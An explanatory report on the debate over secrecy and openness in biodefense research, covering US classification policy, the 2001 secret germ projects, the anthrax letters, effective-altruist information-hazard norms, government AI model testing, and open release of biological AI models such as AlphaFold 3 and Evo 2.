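Much biodefense work is not secret. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) described the Department of Homeland Security's center for studying biological threats. The department first intended to classify all of the center's work, but by 2007 most of its 35 to 50 projects a year were unclassified. A few were "born classified" because they drew on intelligence, and others could become classified if the results revealed a serious weakness. In one case, researchers found a threat to the water supply that a change in technical standards could fix. The center told the Department of Agriculture, and the government revised the standard without explaining why.

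A scientist who joins this system signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases the signer. Cleared staff have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, and they can't take classified notes with them when they leave. Scientists get no public credit for secret results and can't answer critics who call the work pointless. In return, they see intelligence that no university has and can reach people with the power to act on a warning.

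### Why officials want secrecy

Officials' case for restricting information starts from the fact that adversaries read the scientific literature, as American officials do. In 1997 Russian scientists published a paper about an altered anthrax strain that resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon was alarmed enough to plan a secret project in response. Openness also doesn't guarantee that a rival will be open in return. After President Nixon ended the US germ weapons program in 1969, American biodefense research became largely unclassified and the government released much information about its past work. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning germ weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own program.

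Officials also worry that a list of weaknesses would show an attacker what to target. A paper on which vaccines the army lacks would help an attacker choose a weapon, even if it contained no biology that a student didn't know. Under the 2009 order, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified facts if putting them together reveals something new. Scientists find this hard to accept, since a good review article also combines known facts to reveal something new.

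Another reason to restrict sharing is to protect intelligence sources. The Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 human pathogens partly by how likely terrorists were to use them. According to Okutani, the assessment had to be classified because it drew on intelligence. A published ranking might have shown a terrorist group which of its activities the US had noticed, and so helped it find an informant. The analysts doubted some of the intelligence, so they ran their model with and without it. Scientists without clearance could not check what difference it made.

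Finally, officials stress that disclosure is permanent. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts regretted that genetic sequences for some of the deadlier smallpox strains were already public, and didn't know whether anyone could "put the horse back in the barn".

These arguments work best when a few people can fix the problem quietly, as with the water standard, and less well when a fix needs money from Congress or action by hundreds of companies. A third expert in the same interviews favored publicizing vulnerabilities because they "usually don't fix themselves" and governments need political support to act.

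Secret assessments can also go wrong without anyone noticing. During the Second World War, American and British planners had little evidence about German germ weapons, so they assumed that Germany had made at least as much progress as they had. A 1944 intelligence estimate called it "safe to assume" that the Germans were well ahead in anthrax experiments. Okutani reports that Germany did not have the program the planners feared, while the US had spent more than $44 million on its own. Nobody could have debated these assumptions openly during a war, but a peacetime agency that plans in secret can make the same mistake.

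### NSDD-189 and the limits of secrecy

Security officials have accepted that most science should stay open. In the early 1980s they worried that the Soviet bloc was using American technology to build weapons, and some wanted controls on unclassified university research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, which concluded in 1982 that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union but little of it through universities and open science.

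President Reagan followed with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Classification is almost the only way to restrict them, as officials found during the H5N1 dispute. Agencies should consider classification before awarding a grant, so that scientists know the terms before they start.

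Officials had several reasons to accept this. The directive treats the strength of American science as part of national security, and the free exchange of ideas as necessary to that strength. Corson's finding also suggested that controls on universities would do little to stop leaks. The agencies kept their power to classify, and a clear line between classified and open work was probably easier to enforce than a vague category in between. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in Physics Today, credited all sides for the result. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memo to its services, which AAU reproduced for American universities in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

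*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive contained a loophole. The directive also fits biology imperfectly. Corson's panel studied how a rival superpower acquired technology of every kind, so its finding has little bearing on whether one paper could help a small group make a weapon. And an agency can't always predict which grant will produce a dangerous result, as the H5N1 experiments later showed.

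### The secret projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), an investigation in the New York Times, revealed three secret biodefense projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb after failing to obtain a real one. Pentagon experts had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available materials to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs, and the model bomb had no fuse. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a Russian anthrax strain and test whether it could defeat the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving.

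The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but allows defensive research without defining it. Officials said all three projects were defensive, and government lawyers had approved the bomb tests on those grounds. A State Department official replied that the treaty banned building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Some Clinton administration officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same.

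Secrecy also kept parts of the government uninformed. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House didn't know the full scope of the work, that the Pentagon hadn't told it about the germ factory, and that President Clinton was never briefed on the programs. The CIA replied that it had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant committees of Congress on its own work. One former senior official conceded that somebody should have reviewed all the projects for usefulness and consistency with US treaty commitments. Each agency had its own lawyers, but apparently nobody was responsible for judging how the three projects would look together.

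The projects also mattered for diplomacy. Weeks earlier, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain biodefense sites and accept inspections. Many security officials said the agreement would show adversaries where the United States was weak. Some told the Times that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied this and said the agreement had many other problems, above all that it would make biodefense very hard.

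Foreign governments said little in public. One European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefense. James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought such research could be justified but should happen in the open. He called the secret work "foolish, but not illegal". His objection is hard to answer because the legality of such work depends largely on its purpose, which other countries can't judge when the work is secret.

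### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the Times story, someone began mailing anthrax spores to news organizations and later to two US senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

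That August the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins had a security clearance and had helped the FBI analyze the letters. He had died by suicide about a week before the announcement, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

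Investigators had collected more than 1,000 samples of the anthrax strain from laboratories in the US and abroad and checked them for four genetic markers found in the letters. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. The FBI also cited the long nights Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not prove it. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's former colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder without anyone noticing, and other people had access to material from the flask. The FBI answered that its case had never rested on the science alone. The circumstantial case is substantial, but the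 doubts are reasonable.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was someone the system trusted. A panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed his medical records and reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if the army had known about it. Defenders of the system can reply that the army failed to vet one man, and that sharing dangerous material more widely would have created more potential attackers. In 2012 US regulators began requiring laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess staff before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. Critics reply that the biodefense spending that followed the letters also increased the number of people who needed vetting.

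The case is weaker evidence about secrecy, since much of the army's anthrax vaccine research was unclassified. It does show that sharing information only with those who need it offers no protection against misuse by one of those people. That would probably hold even if the FBI identified the correct flask but blamed the wrong man.

### Secrecy in government tests of AI models

Officials now apply similar rules to AI. In November 2024 the US and British government AI safety institutes published results from their joint tests of an Anthropic model, including its scores on biology questions. The US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the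 Worst Possible Time*.

The pause was to last while the government carried out the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls for classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models. It doesn't mention biology. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the finished tests measure hacking ability and that the White House didn't immediately say what metrics it would use.

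The framework itself may be broader. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which could include biological risks. They also said it excludes open models. If so, it would miss most biological design tools, which have open weights.

The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but did not publish it. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for its release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued the group's case that the executive branch was deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products.

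On 30 October 2026 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as the press reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records as the seven-page review framework, a draft order that the government cited as covering its legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited confidential business information and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

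The security case supports some of this secrecy. An attacker could learn from detailed results which model to use, and a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the government's legal authority or the general steps of a review. The government could probably publish those and keep the questions, scores and thresholds secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept important claims about AI on "institutional faith" alone.

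The public still gets some evidence about biological risk from AI companies, outside reviewers and Britain's AI Security Institute, which published overall results on chemistry and biology in December 2025. But an American biologist who can't see the framework can't tell whether government reviewers test new models for biological risk under it, and a cleared colleague who knows may not be allowed to say.

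## The effective-altruist and AI-safety case for withholding dangerous ideas

Effective altruists who work on biosecurity usually have no legal power to enforce secrecy, so they try to persuade one another not to share dangerous ideas. They reason that if talking about a threat makes an engineered pandemic even slightly more likely, the expected harm can outweigh what people would learn from it.

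### From Bostrom to Lewis

The community took its vocabulary from a 2011 paper by Bostrom, who argued for secrecy much less than later uses of the paper suggest. He cataloged the ways true information can do harm, without estimating how common or serious they are. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers too. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He ended by describing two attitudes, one that no longer automatically favors research and one that stays loyal to free inquiry, without choosing between them.

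Other parts of the paper supported caution. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm and has to search for an effective one, so defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses make the search easier. Bostrom also thought that threats to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even if very unlikely.

Seven years later, Lewis and colleagues applied the idea to biotechnology. They argued that the right amount of sharing depends on who is likely to use a finding, so they rejected the usual single scale from openness to secrecy. In their view, the parts of a dangerous project that are hardest to discover are also the most hazardous to reveal. If nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, they advised caution, since underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. They said scientists should then disclose the finding in whatever way helps defenders most and attackers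 least, for example by checking who gets access or by not pointing out a possible misuse.

Lewis and colleagues still leaned toward at least limited disclosure in the case of the supposedly new botulinum toxin, whose sequence scientists had withheld. Withholding it meant that fewer laboratories could work on a treatment, and the worst case was a weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. With the mousepox result, the worst case was an altered smallpox that threatened civilization, so they thought the reasons for publishing it had to be stronger. They also warned against trying to suppress a finding at a late stage, because attackers learn from the public argument which methods experts fear.

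### The argument in steps

The argument begins with the claim that the worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of Lewis's co-authors, now runs the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the main EA funder in the field. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%. If that is even roughly right, a small change in the probability matters more than most of the benefits of an ordinary biology paper.

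Proponents of withholding also argue that defenses are slow and costly. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a set of rules for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) expect that weaknesses in biological systems will often be vastly harder to patch than those in software. They add that learning about a specific threat may not change anyone's plans. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and adaptable vaccines would help against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of.

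Disclosure is also irreversible, as security officials point out. EA writers add that many people may have the same idea and decide separately what to do with it. If 24 of them keep quiet, the 25th can still release it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of the 25 had, say, a 5% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. That is a reason to consult others before publishing, but it also suggests that silence often only delays release. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that the delay can be long, and give the example of Darwin, who worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did.

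Finally, even naming a threat may attract people to it. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies were "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". This is good evidence that a warning can give someone the idea, but it doesn't show that the warnings did more harm than good. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, and the same warnings encouraged governments to prepare.

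### An invented calculation

Bakerlee and Alexanian use an example they call contrived to show how early disclosure adds risk. In it, one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and will become widely known in 10 years if nobody reveals it now. Revealing it today would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, or 50% more. They mistakenly conclude that the total risk would rise by 2.5 percentage points. The increase would be 2.5% of the original risk (half of 5%), so a total risk of 2% would rise to 2.05%.

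A small increase in risk can still matter if the catastrophe is large enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total risk is 2% and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If everyone keeps quiet, the design has a 0.1% chance of causing it, or 100,000 expected deaths. Publishing now raises that to 150,000, but it also gives defenders a ten-year head start, which might remove some of the danger.

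| Choice | Share of the danger that the head start removes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | No head start | 100,000 |
| Publish | None | 150,000 |
| Publish | 10% | 135,000 |
| Publish | One third | 100,000 |
| Publish | 90% | 15,000 |

The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that defenses are slow. If defenders can use the head start to remove more than a third of the danger, publishing saves lives. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect which choice is better, because it multiplies every row equally.

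The size of the risk does matter when publishing has some unrelated benefit. If a paper would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 people, the 50,000 extra expected deaths outweigh that benefit. If the catastrophe were a tenth as likely, publishing would cause only 5,000 extra expected deaths and would be the better choice. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to settle a case like this.

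Revealing the design now adds only about 3% to the period of exposure if somebody else would publish it within a year. Telling a few vaccine developers in private might give defenders most of the head start without telling attackers anything. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that such careful disclosure will sometimes be right.

### Kaufman's comparison with computer security

People who come to biosecurity from software often find all this strange, because their own field became safer by talking about its weaknesses. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, a blog post by a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, listed three habits that are good in computer security and would be bad in biosecurity:

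- Researchers publish detailed accounts of how they found a flaw so that others can find similar ones. They may give the company time to fix it first, but after about 90 days they go public.
- They try to break into any new system, and publish automated tools for finding more weaknesses.
- They follow their curiosity, and ignore anyone who tells them they don't need to know something.

Kaufman thinks these habits have helped computer security enormously because software flaws are fairly easy to repair. The vendor can fix the software, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users usually have cheap ways to protect themselves. But in biology "there is no vendor", a specific fix can take years, a general one may not exist, and protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive.

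To explain the difference, Kaufman imagines a world in which computer security never developed. Driverless cars and robot surgeons run on old, insecure software that nobody remembers how to repair, and they keep working only because the people who could attack them have other priorities. In that world, teaching everyone to look for flaws and publish them would be a disaster. Kaufman finds the caution in EA biosecurity sad but about right.

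He adds that biology's older culture, which grew up around natural disease, is even more open than computer security, because nature can't read a paper and use it against anyone. He considers this culture a very poor fit for a world where people might attack.

The comparison explains a lot, but some biological weaknesses can be fixed almost like software. For example, a DNA synthesis company can change its screening rules. In 2006 the Guardian had part of the smallpox genome delivered to a residential address and published a story about it. Despite their caution, Bakerlee and Alexanian think this probably did more good than harm. Kaufman's reasoning would support more openness about gaps in screening than about a new way to alter a virus, at least if the companies hear about the gaps first.

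### The rules in practice

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their rules for discussion groups, and BlueDot Impact, which runs biosecurity courses, uses a version of them. Under the rules, people should not brainstorm new ways of causing harm, should stick to well-known historical examples where possible, and should concentrate on defenses that work against many threats. They should also ask someone else, ideally a more senior member of the field, before publishing a blog post or organizing a hackathon about catastrophic biological risks.

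Under the guidance, they can also send Bakerlee a form, anonymously if they like, or contact Snyder-Beattie, Alexanian or the course staff. They are asked to say that they have concerns without describing them ("please don't detail them"). The person they contact can then arrange a phone call or a more secure way to talk.

A list of safe topics is meant to make newcomers less afraid of speaking. They can mention that some DNA companies don't screen their orders properly, but shouldn't name the companies. They can discuss published tests of what LLMs know about the classic biological weapons, but should be careful about discussing whether an LLM could think up a new one. If a conversation becomes hazardous, anyone can interrupt or change the subject. They don't have to give a reason, because the reason might draw attention to the idea, though the others may then never find out what was wrong.

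*Global catastrophic biological risks*, a published guide for philanthropists, was written under similar rules. Its author described risky pathogens only in general terms, left out specific weaknesses in biodefense, and asked reviewers to look for hazardous passages before publication.

These rules resemble the government's need-to-know rule but have no official backing. People can hear a dangerous idea without a clearance and repeat it without breaking the law. A US official who thinks the government has wrongly classified something can formally challenge the decision and appeal to an interagency panel. A researcher whose senior colleague advises against publishing can only ask another colleague or publish anyway and damage their reputation somewhat.

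The people who give this advice may also control grant funding. Bakerlee and Snyder-Beattie both worked for Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who asked them about a blog post might also need their approval for a future grant. Bakerlee and Alexanian seem aware of this, because they point out that Alexanian isn't a grantmaker. Other funders may soon make similar judgments more formally, since a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats has advised them to check research proposals for information hazards (NTI, 2026).

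An informal system does have some advantages. It can cover ideas that no government owns or could classify, such as one a student has in a reading group, and people can change its rules quickly. Bakerlee and Alexanian also doubt that formal vetting works very well, citing the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, and the allegations against Bruce Ivins. They discourage even small, trusted groups from brainstorming attacks.

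They call the guidance a work in progress, do not claim to speak for the whole field, and expect some experienced colleagues to disagree. They concede the objection that their norms are awful for understanding the problem ("Agreed, it's awful"), but expect even the best possible compromise to be frustrating.

### Dissent from inside

EA members have been arguing about these norms since at least 2019. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish (2019), in *Bioinfohazards*, accepted much of the case for caution and described many ways sharing information could help malicious or careless people. But they complained that saying "Info hazard!" could end a discussion "by fiat", even when the information was already public, and that nobody could ask for the reasons because those might be hazardous too.

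They then listed the harms of secrecy. Defenders may fail to prepare, talented people may go elsewhere, and members frustrated by strict rules may start a forum with almost no rules. Dangerous work may also continue because nobody outside hears about it. In one of their examples, from the years before Asilomar, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory, told other scientists about a planned experiment with a tumor virus. One of them, Robert Pollack, raised the danger with Berg, whose laboratory had not fully considered the risk.

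Gregory Lewis replied in the comments that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is an old field with powerful interests and many experts who have decades of experience. Newcomers can offend those experts or discredit a good proposal by presenting it badly, even when the subject is safe to discuss. Lewis thought most good ideas succeed only after someone has built support among these experts, and that many of the experts were still wary of EA.

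One author admitted underestimating the politics, but said that people had shut down several careful conversations about disease anyway. The author suspected that many EAs understood the idea of an infohazard better than biology. Lewis's reply may strengthen the complaint, because if people keep quiet partly to protect relationships and reputations, someone who hears only the word "infohazard" can't tell whether they are preventing a catastrophe or avoiding embarrassment.

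*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 EA Forum post by a recipient of an Open Philanthropy scholarship, said that Open Philanthropy effectively controlled all efforts to build the EA biosecurity community. According to the post, the funder's staff were especially cautious and had little time to explain their thinking, so junior people deferred to views they couldn't examine. The post suggested a fuller infohazard manual, a hotline for questions and a private forum.

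The post also described a problem for advocates, who can't persuade a government to spend money if they won't explain the danger. Its example was powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, which would cost $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. To justify that expense, advocates would need to show that a pandemic could be bad enough and that the equipment would work, and both arguments seemed to require details they were reluctant to share.

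One commenter answered that advocates should use the least hazardous argument that is enough to justify what they are asking for. The risk of a natural pandemic already justifies an ordinary stockpile of masks, and the risk of a laboratory accident might justify better ones. This approach works well for modest measures but is less convincing for a very expensive program that makes sense only if a deliberate attack could be far worse than anything in nature. Officials who later learn the real reason for the program may also feel misled.

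The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, a smaller funder, replied that much of the field's secrecy had other causes. Publishing takes time, and funders worry about public relations and upsetting possible donors. These obstacles seemed easier to remove. Alexanian noted that some critics of the guidance thought it encouraged too much deference, while others feared that even warning about information hazards would draw attention to them.

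Secrecy also makes it hard for members to judge how large the risk is. One commenter quoted an 80,000 Hours estimate of around 0.1% for an existential biological catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie later gave a figure at least ten times as high. A student deciding whether to work on biology or AI can't see the scenarios behind either number. Alexanian replied that a global catastrophe is important enough without proof that it could end humanity, and that sharing the details needed for proof probably isn't worth the risk.

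### The funder and AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has since become more open about its strategy, though not about specific threats. In October 2025 Snyder-Beattie's *The Four Pillars* argued that preparing for a list of known pathogens is a good approach to natural disease but "ultimately doomed" against a determined attacker, who can choose something else. Any pathogen must still enter a human body, and the airways are the hardest route to protect. The plan therefore relies on reusable respirators, clean indoor air, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures, most of which require no discussion of how to build a weapon.

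This answers part of the 2023 complaint, because advocates can now point to a public plan with prices and targets. It also strengthens the case for withholding, since a detailed description of one threat adds little if the same respirator protects against nearly all of them. But outsiders must still take some of the reasoning on trust. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie estimates that attacks on human bodies, rather than crops or the environment, account for more than 95% of the risk. He says there are many examples of attackers defeating specific defenses that he won't describe publicly, so he uses well-known cases from the Soviet weapons program instead. Readers can follow the logic but can't check how typical those cases are. One commenter still welcomed the post. According to *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, the funder's biosecurity staff now share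 polished and unpolished research on a blog.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered money for more public discussion. The funder expected to spend over $100 million on biosecurity that year, and its examples of suitable projects included investigative journalism and ways to tell the public about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes that immune systems might not recognize. Publicizing that danger is consistent with the case for withholding other dangerous ideas, because nobody has built such a microbe and scientists can't agree to avoid a danger they haven't heard of. The call contains no rule on information hazards, but it expresses interest in a legal framework for reporting biological threats, which could eventually let worried researchers report to someone other than a funder.

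Coefficient Giving also wants to pay for tests of whether AI models could help experts with dangerous work, and for regular red-teaming of AI companies' safeguards. Bakerlee and Alexanian exempted most published red-teaming of this sort from the norm against brainstorming attacks, because it had concentrated on known dangers and could lead directly to better safeguards. AI-safety researchers still withhold some details, as ABC-Bench's developers did with one of their prompts.

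In Kaufman's terms, an AI model has a vendor. A company that learns of a weakness in a model on its own servers can retrain the model, add a filter or block a user, sometimes within days. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

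## The machine-learning case for releasing models and code

Machine-learning researchers know that release is permanent, but many still think developers should release their models' code and weights, so that others can run the models and check what they can do instead of taking the developer's word for it.

### How release became normal

Machine-learning researchers were arguing about free access long before the current boom. In 2001 about 40 editors and board members resigned from the journal *Machine Learning*, whose publisher charged for access, and backed a free online rival. Researchers also came to depend on public datasets and shared tests, so a team that claimed a better way to recognize objects in photographs had to prove it on the same photographs as everyone else. Google and Facebook later gave away the software they used to build neural networks, and gained a supply of engineers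 who already knew how to use it.

Even so, researchers often couldn't repeat each other's results, sometimes because a paper left out a crucial setting. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and asked authors to share their code. The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019.

Weights became more important as models grew. A university that can't afford to train a large model gains little from having the code as well as the paper. With the weights, it can test the model and adapt it at a small fraction of the original cost. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early LLM, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released the full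 model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Much of the case for release is the same as the life scientists' case for publishing, which is that other people can check the work and build on it. Machine-learning researchers also worry that if a few companies hold the best models, those companies will decide what everyone else can study.

### AlphaFold 3

All of these arguments came up in 2024 in a dispute over AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's series of AI models for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which allowed ten predictions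 a day for non-commercial work. The site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could try it on a new drug.

Six days later, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody could verify the paper's claims. The letter's ten authors included Anthony Gitter, who later called for "open science by default", and Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper did include pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run, but Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning it into a working program would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought the paper's level of detail was fine for a company website and not for a scientific journal. More than 1,000 scientists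 had signed the letter by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

The signatories could point to how people had used AlphaFold 2. According to GEN, Dunbrack's review of the AlphaFold 3 paper described how other scientists had used the earlier model's code to run predictions in bulk and to adapt the model to particular types of protein, neither of which DeepMind had offered directly. Researchers had also studied where the model failed. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University rebuilt it and found that it could roughly predict one common protein shape after training only on a different one. But Wankowicz said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that the rebuilding had shown that AlphaFold 2 was memorizing known structures and using them to predict similar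 ones. The two accounts give rather different impressions of how far to trust the model on an unfamiliar protein. Outsiders could investigate the question only because they had the code.

*Nature* defended its decision partly on security grounds. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal considers many factors when authors don't share code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". This defense was odd because DeepMind had already concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security, and found no material increase in risk compared with similar tools already available.

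DeepMind was opening only a website at the time, so its conclusion didn't necessarily apply to releasing the weights. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that the company never gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. Its stated reason was commercial. A *Nature* news report, quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, says DeepMind wanted to balance research access against its business interests, and Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. A machine-learning researcher who followed the dispute would have some reason to be suspicious the next time someone cited biosecurity to justify secrecy.

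*Nature* made a stronger argument in an editorial later that month. It said journals should work with companies to publish more of their research, since most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in a peer-reviewed journal. AlQuraishi replied that *Nature* seemed to have a double standard, because it expects academics to provide their code.

Once the letter had more than 500 signatures, DeepMind quickly gave way and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use, but scientists have to request the weights. They give their name, country and non-commercial organization on the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, and Google can refuse anyone. Each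 copy of the weights contains a unique identifier, and users may not share the weights outside their organization or train a competing model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

These rules seem meant mainly to protect a product, but some people want similar ones for security reasons. The 2026 paper *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for the users of biological AI tools. DeepMind's form suggests that many academics will accept identity checks if the alternative is no access.

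The restrictions didn't stop other teams from building similar models, and Wankowicz told Science News that some had come close to AlphaFold 3. In October 2025 a consortium led by AlQuraishi launched OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that companies can also use. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the model's training data, weights and code, and reported that it was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of prediction. By then, Scientific American reported, Isomorphic Labs had a more powerful model, which it described in a technical report but did not release. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, keeping it closed would only have delayed misuse.

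### Models trained without viruses

Developers can try to make a biological design tool safer to release by leaving some data out of its training. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 without millions of viral sequences, including some from pathogens that the US government regulates most strictly, and also filtered out keywords related to pathogens.

The company's Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that the model remained useful for most purposes but had become worse at some tasks, including predicting viral fitness, roughly how well a version of a virus survives and reproduces. Vaccine researchers care about this because a vaccine has to work against the versions that spread. Sofroniew acknowledged that the model was therefore less valuable to them and said the company would consider including viral sequences in future models.

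The outside experts who reviewed ESM3 agreed fairly easily, possibly because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. At the same workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, said that reviewers of a report on weaknesses in DNA screening had, by contrast, disagreed widely. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence because the authors kept removing material until everyone was satisfied. How a developer sets up a review may therefore affect the outcome as much as the model does.

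Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released with open weights in 2025, works on DNA instead of proteins. It learned from trillions of DNA letters from many forms of life, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. This limited the model at first, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that it did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

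However, a later review, *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), says open release may undermine such exclusions, and cites experts who question whether leaving out pathogen data prevents much. If skilled people can undo an exclusion, it would mainly hold back less skilled people, whether they wanted to make a vaccine or a weapon.

Most developers haven't tried anything of this kind, and only 3% of the biological AI tools in the survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have any safeguards. Many such tools would be of little use to an attacker, which makes the figure less alarming than it sounds, but developers often don't check which tools those are. In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers warned that new models often come out without basic safety assessments, and *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) was still reporting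 that warning in September.

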